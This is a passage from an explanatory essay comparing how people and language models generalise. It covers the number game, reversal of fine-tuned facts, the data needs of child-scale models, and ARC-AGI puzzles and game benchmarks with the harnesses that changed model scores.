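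The order of the questions could also hide a lag in how well people did on new pictures. They answered the training questions during each round and the test questions after it, when they had learned more. In the last round, they did 3.6 points better on training pictures than on new ones. Since the lag averaged almost zero across all rounds, they must have done slightly better on new pictures in the earlier ones. The human results also come from only seven people, because the researchers excluded one who started above chance and four who didn't clearly improve.

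### Guessing a concept from a few numbers

People seem to need very few examples to learn a concept in the number game. A player sees some numbers between 1 and 100 that fit a hidden concept, and judges whether other numbers fit it too. According to *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), people who have seen only the number 16 think there is around a 50% chance that 64 fits. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are almost certain that the other powers of two fit, consider 24 possible and think 23 extremely unlikely.

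The examples may suggest a rule, such as "powers of two", or a neighbourhood, such as "between 10 and 20". A Bayesian model of the game considers many rules and every possible neighbourhood. Each hypothesis h starts with a prior probability P(h), which the model updates after seeing n examples, X:

P(h | X) ∝ P(h) × 1/|h|ⁿ

Here |h| is the number of numbers that fit the hypothesis, and a hypothesis that excludes any of the examples gets a probability of zero. The formula favours smaller sets, which researchers call the size principle. If the concept were "even numbers", four examples would be unlikely to all be powers of two.

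Suppose the examples are 15, 39 and 35, and the question is whether 41 belongs. To keep the calculation short, consider one rule and two neighbourhoods, with half the prior probability for the rule and half for the neighbourhoods:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Size | Prior/size³, in millionths | Probability after the examples | Contains 41? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 0.50 | 50 | 4.0 | 16% | Yes |
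| 15 to 39 | 0.25 | 25 | 16.0 | 63% | No |
| 10 to 45 | 0.25 | 36 | 5.4 | 21% | Yes |

The model adds the probabilities of the hypotheses that contain 41, giving 16% + 21% = 37%. A learner that considered only rules would be certain that 41 belongs.

Recent language models behave like that second learner. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CogGym* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 accepted 41 every time, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. Only two of 11 people accepted it. Neither answer is wrong, and the researchers picked this case because the disagreement was striking. But they also found a more general difference across 258 experiments on everyday reasoning. In the experiments that used text, the best model's average answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, whereas one group of people's averages would be expected to explain about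 93% of the variation in another's.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people with OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples. When two examples were close together, such as 10 and 3, people became less willing to accept a number the further it was from them. o1-mini relied more on rules. A Bayesian model fitted people's answers best with 90% of its prior on rules, and fitted o1-mini's best with 100%.

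People and o1-mini differed most after a single example. People accepted nearby numbers and some that followed a rule, such as other multiples of 5 after seeing 10, but o1-mini rarely accepted any number except the example. With four examples, o1-mini's answers fitted the Bayesian model about as well as people's did.

Bazigaran and Sohn explain this by how o1-mini chooses between hypotheses. A version of the Bayesian model that ignores the prior and picks whichever hypothesis makes the examples most probable fitted o1-mini better than the full model did. After one example, this version picks the "neighbourhood" that contains only that number, because a hypothesis of size 1 makes the example most probable. This doesn't fit well with the finding that o1-mini relies entirely on rules, because such a learner could never choose a neighbourhood. The formulas describe o1-mini's answers, but it may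 not calculate anything like them.

The evidence that people weigh several hypotheses is also indirect. Each human score is an average of yes-or-no answers from at least nine people. If half of them were sure of a rule and half were sure of a neighbourhood, the average would look as if people had weighed both hypotheses, even though nobody was unsure. A model's repeated answers come from a single system, and in the *CogGym* experiments they usually varied much less than different people's answers.

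### Learning who is better at chess

In the number game, a language model learns from its prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Engineers can also fine-tune a model, which means changing its weights by training it further on new material. *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) compares both methods with human learning.

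The experiment used an invented ranking of five famous Americans (Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy) by skill at chess. The order varied between participants. Learners never saw the ranking. They answered true-or-false questions about neighbours in it, such as whether Lincoln is better than Einstein, and then found out the right answer. During this training, the two names in a pair always appeared in the same order. The test covered every pair in both orders, so only eight of its 40 questions were familiar. The rest required learners to reverse a fact (if A is better than B, B is worse than A) or to link several facts (if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C).

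Of 72 people, 54 learned the original facts well enough to continue. On the whole test, they averaged 90% when Einstein ranked above Presley, as most people would expect, and 86% when Presley ranked higher. Three fine-tuned models with about 70 billion weights averaged 79% and 73% in the same two conditions. The models had learned the original facts perfectly, but did no better than guessing on reversed facts. Fine-tuning also took about 35 passes through the material to exceed 90% on the original facts, while people took ten.

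People learned the facts in different ways. Some said they had turned the separate facts into one ranked list while learning, although nobody had asked them to. Others remembered the facts separately and combined them when a question required it. According to the test, 37 people relied heavily on a ranking. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the other 17, and they compared items far apart in the ranking roughly as quickly as neighbouring items.

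The representation thesis would predict this, since a list that records each person's place once makes every comparison easy. But participants weren't randomly assigned to a strategy, so those who built a ranking may have been better at reasoning. Participants may also have misreported their strategy, though those who said they used a ranking were much more likely to write the ranking down correctly.

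Han and McClelland then gave Llama 3.1 the finished ranking in its prompt, and it answered almost every question correctly. It wrote about the same amount of reasoning for near and distant pairs. When given only the facts relevant to each question, it did about as well as people but wrote more for distant pairs. The model could therefore use a good representation that it hadn't built. But the ranking left it little to work out, so this is weaker evidence than a model that learned to build rankings would provide.

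With all the facts in the prompt, the models did better than after fine-tuning but still worse than people, even when they could reason first. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the leading models of 2026 would find it easy to put five names in order this way. But that wouldn't show whether fine-tuning a model on separate facts would now lead it to form the ranking.

### Training compared with prompting

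A larger experiment also found that models often generalise better from a prompt than from fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material by each method. One set of sentences described fictional celebrities with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of...", and the model then had to give the name that matched a description. It was almost always right when the descriptions were in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it preferred names that it had seen at the end of other sentences.

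They also used invented words to describe a small world of animals and objects. For example, if gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony. Prompting again beat fine-tuning on reversals and on conclusions that combined two facts. Prompting helped very little when the material gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer everything else. Fine-tuning did better on reversals here than with the celebrities, probably because the model could also work out the answer from related facts.

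Lampinen and colleagues then improved fine-tuning by putting the material in a model's prompt, asking it to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and adding these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked much better, and in many cases better than prompting. The extra computation added no new facts about the invented world but made implied facts explicit, much as people did when they worked out a chess ranking during the lesson.

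Prompting doesn't always work better than fine-tuning, though. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages whose strings of symbols follow a hidden grammar. They used the same examples, up to 1,024 strings, for both methods and tested whether a model assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to slightly altered ones. Fine-tuning was usually better on new strings from the same language. The two methods did equally well on related languages with different grammars, but neither worked unless the new language was close to the old one.

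Ghosh and colleagues blame unfair comparisons for many of the earlier disagreements. Some studies gave one method more examples or a larger model, and others stopped fine-tuning after a single pass. The type of task probably matters too. A reversed fact follows logically from the original, so a model can derive it while reading the prompt. A string of symbols doesn't logically imply anything, so the learner has to pick up its patterns from many examples, which suits fine-tuning.

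### Words heard and words read

The contrast seems greatest in language. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) estimates that a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, whereas Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 150,000 times as many. A different estimate, 350 million words by college age, reduces the ratio to about 43,000. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a more general figure of 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children need.

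These ratios compare different kinds of experience. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), which cites the college-age estimate, points out that people hear words in a rich context while models receive only text. Models also learn far more facts than any child. It would be fairer to ask how much a network can learn from as many words as a child hears.

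Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge train language models on at most 100 million words, which they may repeat up to ten times. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many teams in the 2025 round arranged the training texts in an order meant to help, such as from easy to hard, but that changing the network's design or what it had to predict worked better. This counts somewhat against Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that the order of learning explains fractured representations, although sorting texts only crudely imitates how children learn.

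The organisers also considered replacing the tests that require fine-tuning with prompts that contain no examples, but concluded that robust in-context learning doesn't emerge from so little data. They cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that support in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Large models' ability to learn quickly from a prompt therefore seems to depend on far more data than a child receives, at least with ordinary training. Lake and Baroni's work training a network on miniature languages suggests that more direct training could produce this ability sooner.

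Recordings from individual homes are closer to a child's experience. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that models trained on transcripts from children aged 6 to 36 months improved acceptably at grammar as the data grew, but did less well on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial texts. This may be because transcripts leave out what children see, such as the cup a parent is talking about. The recordings also capture only part of what a child hears. The pooled collection in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) has 4.67 million words, while a child can hear tens of millions by early childhood.

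### Children speed up

Children may close some of the data gap by getting better at learning. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, at several ages between 8 and 36 months. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

(age)^κ

If κ is 1, each hour of language counts as much as the last, so a child who is 10% older has 10% higher odds of saying the word. Frank's estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. With κ = 11, being 10% older multiplies the odds by 1.1¹¹, or about 2.9. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

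Frank then trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For these models, κ was close to 1. Each increase in data removed a constant proportion of the remaining error, as the usual scaling laws predict.

The acceleration in children's word learning could come from better representations, since a child who knows many words can use them to work out a new one. It could also come from maturing memory, faster processing or clearer speech. Frank's data can't separate these causes, because children's brains and vocabularies grow together. Parents' reports and a network's word predictions are different kinds of evidence, but children still had much higher values when he analysed both with the same method.

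### How much did evolution contribute?

One objection to the word counts is that they leave out most of human training. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a newborn inherits the results. A network starts from random weights, so its training has to supply what people get from both evolution and childhood. On this view, people need fewer words because of what they inherit, not because they learn more efficiently.

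The human genome limits how much of this inheritance can be specific knowledge. It has about three billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify each of the brain's connections, which number 100 trillion by a very loose estimate. Genes can still determine the brain's general layout, what infants pay attention to and how connections change with experience. Such inheritance would make people better at learning even where they have no inborn knowledge, as with invented chess rankings.

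In the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern doubts that inborn knowledge explains much. Some prey animals can walk within hours of birth, while human babies need more than 5,000 hours before they can crawl, and the human brain looks like a larger version of other primates' brains. Late crawling is weak evidence, though, because a baby's body also has to develop. Gwern also rejects the idea that sight and sound make up for people encountering fewer words than language models do, because most of what people see and hear is repetitive, and people who are blind or deaf often have normal reasoning ability.

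When Huber and colleagues gave networks some earlier experience with photographs, the networks learned new categories from 36 pictures about as well as adults did. Much of people's apparent efficiency may therefore come from what they already know, whether inherited or learned.

### Gwern's conjecture about bias and variance

Gwern offers another explanation, which the essay labels speculative. It starts from a standard way of dividing up a learner's average squared error:

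error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a learner's average answer, over many training samples, is from the truth. Variance is how much its answers differ between those samples, and noise is the part of the data that no learner could predict. The error of the network that copied odd numbers is pure bias. Every time it is trained from scratch, it answers 0.5 instead of 0 for the last digit of every even number, so its squared error is 0.25 and its variance is zero.

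Gwern conjectures that language models keep variance low while brains keep bias low. A language model trains on an enormous amount of text and settles on the nearest solution that fits, which includes many memorised details and shortcuts. It does well on familiar problems but makes systematic mistakes on hard or unusual ones. A brain has far more connections and far less data. It performs badly for years as it forgets most details and keeps changing its solution, but it eventually finds a more general method.

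To imitate this, Gwern proposes training a network with perhaps 100 trillion weights on about 100 million words. Training would alternate between large and small adjustments to the weights. The large ones would "catapult" the network out of solutions based on memorising, and the small ones would refine the next solution it found. If the conjecture is right, the network should store fewer facts than current models but generalise better and be much harder to fool with slightly altered inputs.

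Some evidence fits Gwern's idea. People in the picture experiment learned the training items less thoroughly than the networks did but generalised about as well, and larger networks usually learn more from each example. However, Huber and colleagues found no link between network size and generalisation lag, though their networks were tiny compared with the one Gwern has in mind. Grokking in small networks also doesn't show that the same would happen with ordinary language.

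### A gap in representations or in learning?

The chess experiment supports part of the representation thesis. The fine-tuned models generalised badly from separate facts, while a model of the same kind generalised well from a ranking. But the model already had the concept of a ranking, since it used one when it appeared in the prompt. It just didn't apply that concept to what it was learning. This suggests that the poor generalisation comes less from a lack of concepts than from training that doesn't use them to reorganise new material.

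The experiment with added consequences is the best evidence for this view, because the researchers kept the same facts and still trained by gradient descent. The added sentences did improve coverage, as a defender of the scale thesis could point out, but a model derived them from facts already in the data, so the original problem wasn't missing information. If models can derive such consequences for themselves at scale, the gap might close without a new type of network.

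A theory about learning also explains why people had no advantage with the 36 pictures, since sorting similar objects, unlike reversing and linking facts, doesn't require a learner to derive anything. The theory explains the number game less well. o1-mini hardly generalised after one example, which could reflect its concepts of number, how it chose between them or how it interpreted the instructions.

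One could test the theory by having some participants in the chess experiment repeat random digits aloud while learning the facts, which would leave them little chance to reorganise the facts into a ranking. If they then failed on reversed facts as the fine-tuned models did, active reorganisation would explain the difference. If they could still reverse the facts easily, people must store even a single fact in a form that works in both directions, and the representation thesis would be right that the difference lies in how people store facts rather than in their learning strategy.

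## Puzzles and games designed to be unfamiliar

Researchers can more directly test how learners handle novelty by inventing tasks that neither people nor networks could have practised. The AI researcher François Chollet published the best-known collection, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. It is now called ARC-AGI-1, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and has two successors.

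### Chollet's reasoning and a grid puzzle

A high score on a familiar task may reflect only practice, so it is poor evidence of how a system would handle a new one. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test how well a system works out new rules from a few examples. To make the comparison with people fair, he limited the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or soon after. It includes ideas about objects, numbers and simple geometry, but no language or facts about the world. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) quotes his claim that ARC can measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence".

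Limiting the puzzles to core knowledge doesn't give a network that knowledge. A network could therefore still score low because it lacks knowledge that people have from evolution.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. In an example from Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, any group of fewer than three connected tiles of the same colour turns green. Language models usually receive the colours as numbers. With 0 for black, 5 for grey and 3 for green, a small pair might be:

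```
before       after
5 5 0 0      5 5 0 0
5 0 0 5      5 0 0 3
0 0 0 5      0 0 0 3
```

This pair also fits other rules, such as "everything in the last column turns green". More pairs would exclude some of these, and the solver should prefer the simplest rule that still fits.

Ahn and colleagues gave 75 of the original puzzles to 260 people, who had up to three attempts at each. Average accuracy was about 90% in a supervised group and 80% online. People who got a puzzle wrong often submitted the same wrong grid. Participants became faster over the session but slightly less accurate, so practice with the format didn't seem to make them better at finding rules.

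The human level depends on who takes the test. Beger and colleagues cite an average of 64% on one public set of ARC puzzles, whereas *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on a private set. Each puzzle in the harder ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two people without special training, but between two and ten people tried each one, so a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

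### From 0% to more than 95%

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on ARC's public training puzzles, so the test puzzles were new to it but their format was not.

ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for AI systems for less than two years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, holds a yearly competition for systems that work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. Commercial models scored even higher. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

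Many of the successful systems write programs instead of producing the answer directly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one in which several copies of an open language model each write and test a program that transforms the example grids, and another process then inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Writing a program lets a system check a rule against every example before using it, which an ordinary network answering in one step can't do.

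Small models have improved too. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 handmade games, each with several levels. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a player receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of allowed actions. The player is not told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and then plan.

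The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number taken by people playing the game for the first time. Counting only completed levels would reward a program that tried everything until something worked. A model scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. It loses points for wasted actions as well as unfinished levels, so a score of 50% doesn't mean it finished half the games.

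The human baseline is demanding. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people can solve all the games, meaning that each game was solved by some people. But *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

Models started far below that. The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, the latter by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

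This last result is relevant to Sutskever's suggestion that people learn more from each example than models do. Each action in a game gives the player information about the rules, and Astra usually needed fewer actions than a typical person to learn the rules and win. The count excludes the computation Astra did between actions and the enormous amount of text it had learned from beforehand. But the result shows that a model can learn quickly from new experience after training.

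### Two explanations of the early failures

The early failures looked like problems with concepts. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reviewed 160 recorded attempts by the two models, which had both scored below 1%. The models often identified what an action did without inferring a general rule from it. They also misidentified the games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which players knock out bricks with a ball.

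Winning a level could even hurt a model's performance on the next one. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while relying on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but Opus kept relying on this assumption, clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

OpenAI found a simpler cause for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%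 to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

The same forgetting may have contributed to the failures in May, but it can't easily explain why Opus kept a false theory, since Opus remembered that theory.

OpenAI had an interest in a better score for its own model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize later began publishing results for both kinds of harness. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the standard harness as carrying forward the notes a model selects, and the "Provider Adapter" as preserving the model's reasoning and compacting long conversations.

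| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The higher figure for each model appears in the foundation's results list, and Faisal gives the standard scores for the last three. The list doesn't include the harness used for Fable's 97.7%, which was presumably the adapter. Which model comes first depends on the harness.

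Extra thinking seems to have partly made up for Astra's lost memory, by letting it work out again what it had already discovered. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none".

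### What a harness can and cannot supply

Sol's score tripled when it could keep its own reasoning, even though that reasoning added no information about the games. This would not have happened if Sol had been unable to form the concepts it needed, so at least part of its failure was due to memory.

However, a harness can also contain its designers' concepts. Noqta reports that when the foundation tested a harness built for particular public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. The 97.1% reflects the designers' understanding of that game at least as much as the model's.

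Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, lies between these cases. With Schema, the model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter, then writes the rules of the game as a program. It checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, corrects the program and uses it to plan. The model's weights stay the same. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, 38.3% with a better memory and 95.35% with Schema.

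This comparison exaggerates the effect a little. Schema first ran Sol at a lower reasoning setting, reran any game on which Sol scored below 80 at the maximum setting, and kept the better score. Schema's developers could also study the public games while designing it. Even so, missing concepts in Sol's weights seem unlikely to explain the difference between 13% and 95%. Sol could already describe objects, write rules and test them, but it didn't do so reliably until the harness required it.

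Schema made Sol write a precise account of each game and test its predictions, so the result can't separate the effect of a better representation from the effect of a changed procedure. A defender of the representation thesis could reasonably argue that the precise account improved generalisation by giving Sol a better representation. On this view, a player needs a representation of the particular game, which nobody can have before playing it, and Sol's own account may have been vague.

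*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models...?* (Rodionov, 2026) identifies the same problem with an earlier agent. That agent wrote programs, regularly simplified them and checked that they reproduced past events exactly, so nobody could tell which of these steps had made it successful. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reports that keeping a full log of the game and letting the model search it gave scores similar to Schema's, while the model processed between a quarter and a sixth as much text. If that is right, an explicit program of the rules is useful but not essential, and reliable access to past events may matter more.

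Memory and procedure don't explain everything, because newer models do much better under similar conditions. TNW points out that the fair comparison between Sol and Astra uses the standard harness for both, where Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. According to ARC Prize, a team using a small open model found that hand-designed tools made the model perform worse, and credited its progress to better base models and the ability to process images.

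### Astra's shorthand

Astra did much of what Schema required of Sol, without being instructed to. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of the game and to plan its moves. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a fragment that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". The fragment records the level, the direction a central part was pointing, and the lengths of the moving parts.

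This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind needed, since the symbol for the hub can appear in any rule with the same meaning. But the symbols are in the text Astra writes, and we don't know whether the network has anything similar inside. Marcus, who devised the task of copying even numbers, has argued for symbolic models for years and sees the result as vindicating his view. He adds that the key question is how robust the ability is.

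The rule a model writes down may not match what it does. One could test this by changing a single entry in Astra's notes, such as the direction of the hub, and checking whether Astra's next moves fit the altered entry. If they did, the notes would be part of how Astra chooses its moves.

ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether Astra's rules resemble the ones people form, because two players could win with the same number of actions while dividing the game into different objects. Studies of the simpler grid puzzles have examined this question more closely.

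### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles that Moskvichev's team published in 2023. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with 30 test items each. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people, and each concept appears in many settings.

On all 480 items, OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid 77.1% of the time when it received the puzzles as numbers. People, who saw pictures, were right 73.0% of the time. Judged by performance alone, o3 had reached the human level. To learn about its competence, the researchers also asked each solver to state the rule, and put the rules into three classes:

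- Intended: the rule uses the concept that the puzzle is about.
- Unintended: the rule fits all the examples but relies on something else.
- Incorrect: the rule doesn't fit the examples.

One puzzle shows a row of colours, each represented by a number, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 used a shortcut that happened to work on the test grid. Its rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This would also work for the row 1, 4, 7, where each number occurs once and the second smallest, 4, is in the middle. But for the row 4, 1, 7, the rule still gives 4, although the middle colour is 1. The numbers only label the colours, so their numerical order should not matter.

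The main comparison of rules used models that could also run Python programs, which slightly lowered their scores on puzzles given as numbers:

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

The models' rules also mentioned objects and shapes less often than people's did, and cells, rows and numbers more often.

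The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended or incorrect, the human share of such rules would have been 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since many people probably didn't bother to explain themselves. About 91% of the human rules that the researchers could classify were intended.

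A bigger problem is that the models received the puzzles as grids of numbers and people did not. People given the numbers might also start sorting them, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had taken high scores on these same numerical puzzles as a sign of human-like abstraction, and that their own results are enough to undermine that inference. This is fair, but it leaves open how much of the difference between people and models comes from the models' concepts and how much from the format.

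The models may also not have used the rules they stated. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the one when it had added in another way. The evidence is better for these puzzles, because the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, even when both were wrong. But when the researchers ran 48 items three times, each model's rule stayed in the same class on only about 55% of them. One answer is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has the concept "middle".

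### Pictures reverse the pattern

The models scored much lower when they received the puzzles as pictures. At the same reasoning setting, o3's score fell from 77.1% to 5.6%, or to 29.2% if it could use Python to analyse the image. The models stated the intended rule for more items than they solved. With Python, o3 stated it for 40.0% of the items and solved 29.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated it for 23.5% and solved 5.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 stated it for 14.4% and solved 6.9%.

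Much of the models' difficulty was in seeing the grid. They often misjudged how many rows and columns it had, which made an exactly correct answer impossible. A researcher who looked only at scores would have overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts when the models saw numbers and underestimated it when they saw pictures.

All three models date from 2025, and far stronger ones have replaced them. Preliminary experiments by the same team suggested that models also rely too much on the usual number codes in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Shuffling which number stands for which colour would be a simple way to check this in current models. The intended rules would still work, but a rule like Claude's would usually give a different answer.

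### Ten tests of the same rule

With only one test grid, an unintended rule can give the right answer by luck. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made this less likely by testing each rule on ten grids. Their generator builds a puzzle from three parts: a layout, a way of selecting objects and an operation to apply to them. For example, it can place red cells inside and outside a yellow rectangle, select those inside and turn them green. Selecting the cells above some object instead gives a puzzle about "above and below".

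The dataset has 1,600 newly generated puzzles, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, with three examples each. Every puzzle was checked by hand, and the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous were corrected. Of the eight open reasoning models tested, from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT-OSS and Phi families, Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63.48% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten for 23.17%.

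The low figure partly reflects how strict the test is. A solver who understood every rule but got 14% of the grids wrong would get all ten right on only about 22% of the puzzles. But if Qwen's chance of getting each grid right had been 63.48%, it would have got all ten right on about 1% of the puzzles, so it had evidently mastered some rules but not others. Mondorf and colleagues didn't give the puzzles to people, so we can't say how consistent a person would be.

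These models are well behind the frontier. ARC Prize lists a later Qwen model of the same size at 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better on the new puzzles, but no one has tested their stated rules or their consistency.

Qwen3.5-27B did best on "centre" (83.27%) and worst on "count" (33.30%), "same and different" (36.27%) and "order" (40.27%). "Same and different" and "order" puzzles often require comparing objects. Counting may instead have been hard because the new puzzles showed the count as stripes laid over the original grid, a format that is probably rare in training data.

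Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network, with 18 million weights, on only the example grids. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.59% of the test grids right and completed 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it got 77.4% right and completed 58.3%, more than any of the reasoning models, which had seen only three. The network's design was the same both times, so its earlier performance had been limited by how much the examples covered. But people are expected to manage with three examples, and the result doesn't explain what would allow a network to do the same.

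### Grouping puzzles by operation

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the models represent the puzzles. They recorded a model's internal activity just after it had read the three examples, when it should have been able to infer the rule. They then measured how often two puzzles that shared a feature produced more similar activity than two that didn't. If the shared feature made no difference, this would happen 50% of the time.

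Qwen3.5-27B's early layers grouped puzzles mainly by the layout of the grid, and its later layers mainly by the operation, such as recolouring, moving or removing objects. Where grouping by operation was strongest, puzzles with the same operation were closer together than puzzles with different operations 73.4% of the time. The figure was 64.5% for puzzles with the same ConceptARC concept and 57.7% for those with the same way of selecting objects. Comparing only puzzles that looked alike lowered the figure for operations by 1.8 points, so the model wasn't simply grouping similar pictures. The small network grouped puzzles by operation even more strongly, at 86.2%.

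The models therefore have abstractions that apply across very different puzzles, which counts against the idea that they store only disconnected fragments. But these abstractions differ somewhat from the ones the puzzle designers intended. For example, the models represent a puzzle about recolouring what is inside a box as more similar to other recolouring puzzles than to other puzzles about what is inside something.

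We don't know whether this grouping is inhuman, because nobody asked people to group the puzzles. They might also think first of what to do and only then of where to do it. The grouping also doesn't predict the models' mistakes as the representation thesis would suggest. If weak grouping by spatial concept caused mistakes, Qwen3.5-27B should do worst on concepts that determine which objects to select, such as "inside and outside". It did slightly better on these (66.04%) than on concepts that name an operation (60.92%).

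Mondorf and colleagues point out that these comparisons are only correlations, and the models may not use the grouping at all when they answer. To test this, they propose shifting a model's activity from one group towards another while it works on a puzzle. If shifting the activity from "recolour" towards "remove" made the model delete objects, that would show the grouping is part of how it solves the puzzle.

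## Experiments that change the representations

Mondorf and colleagues propose shifting a model's activity while it solves a puzzle. This would show whether the model uses a representation, but not whether a better one would help it generalise. To test the latter, researchers have to change how a network represents things while keeping its data and size the same, then test it on new cases.

Some of the interventions described so far don't meet this standard because they also changed the training data. Training on repainted photographs made networks rely on shape, and training on more combinations made their codes for shape and colour additive. Two newer methods act on representations more directly. One brings vision networks closer to human judgements of similarity, and the other rewards a network for regular internal activity, whether or not that activity is humanlike.

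### Teaching networks what people find similar

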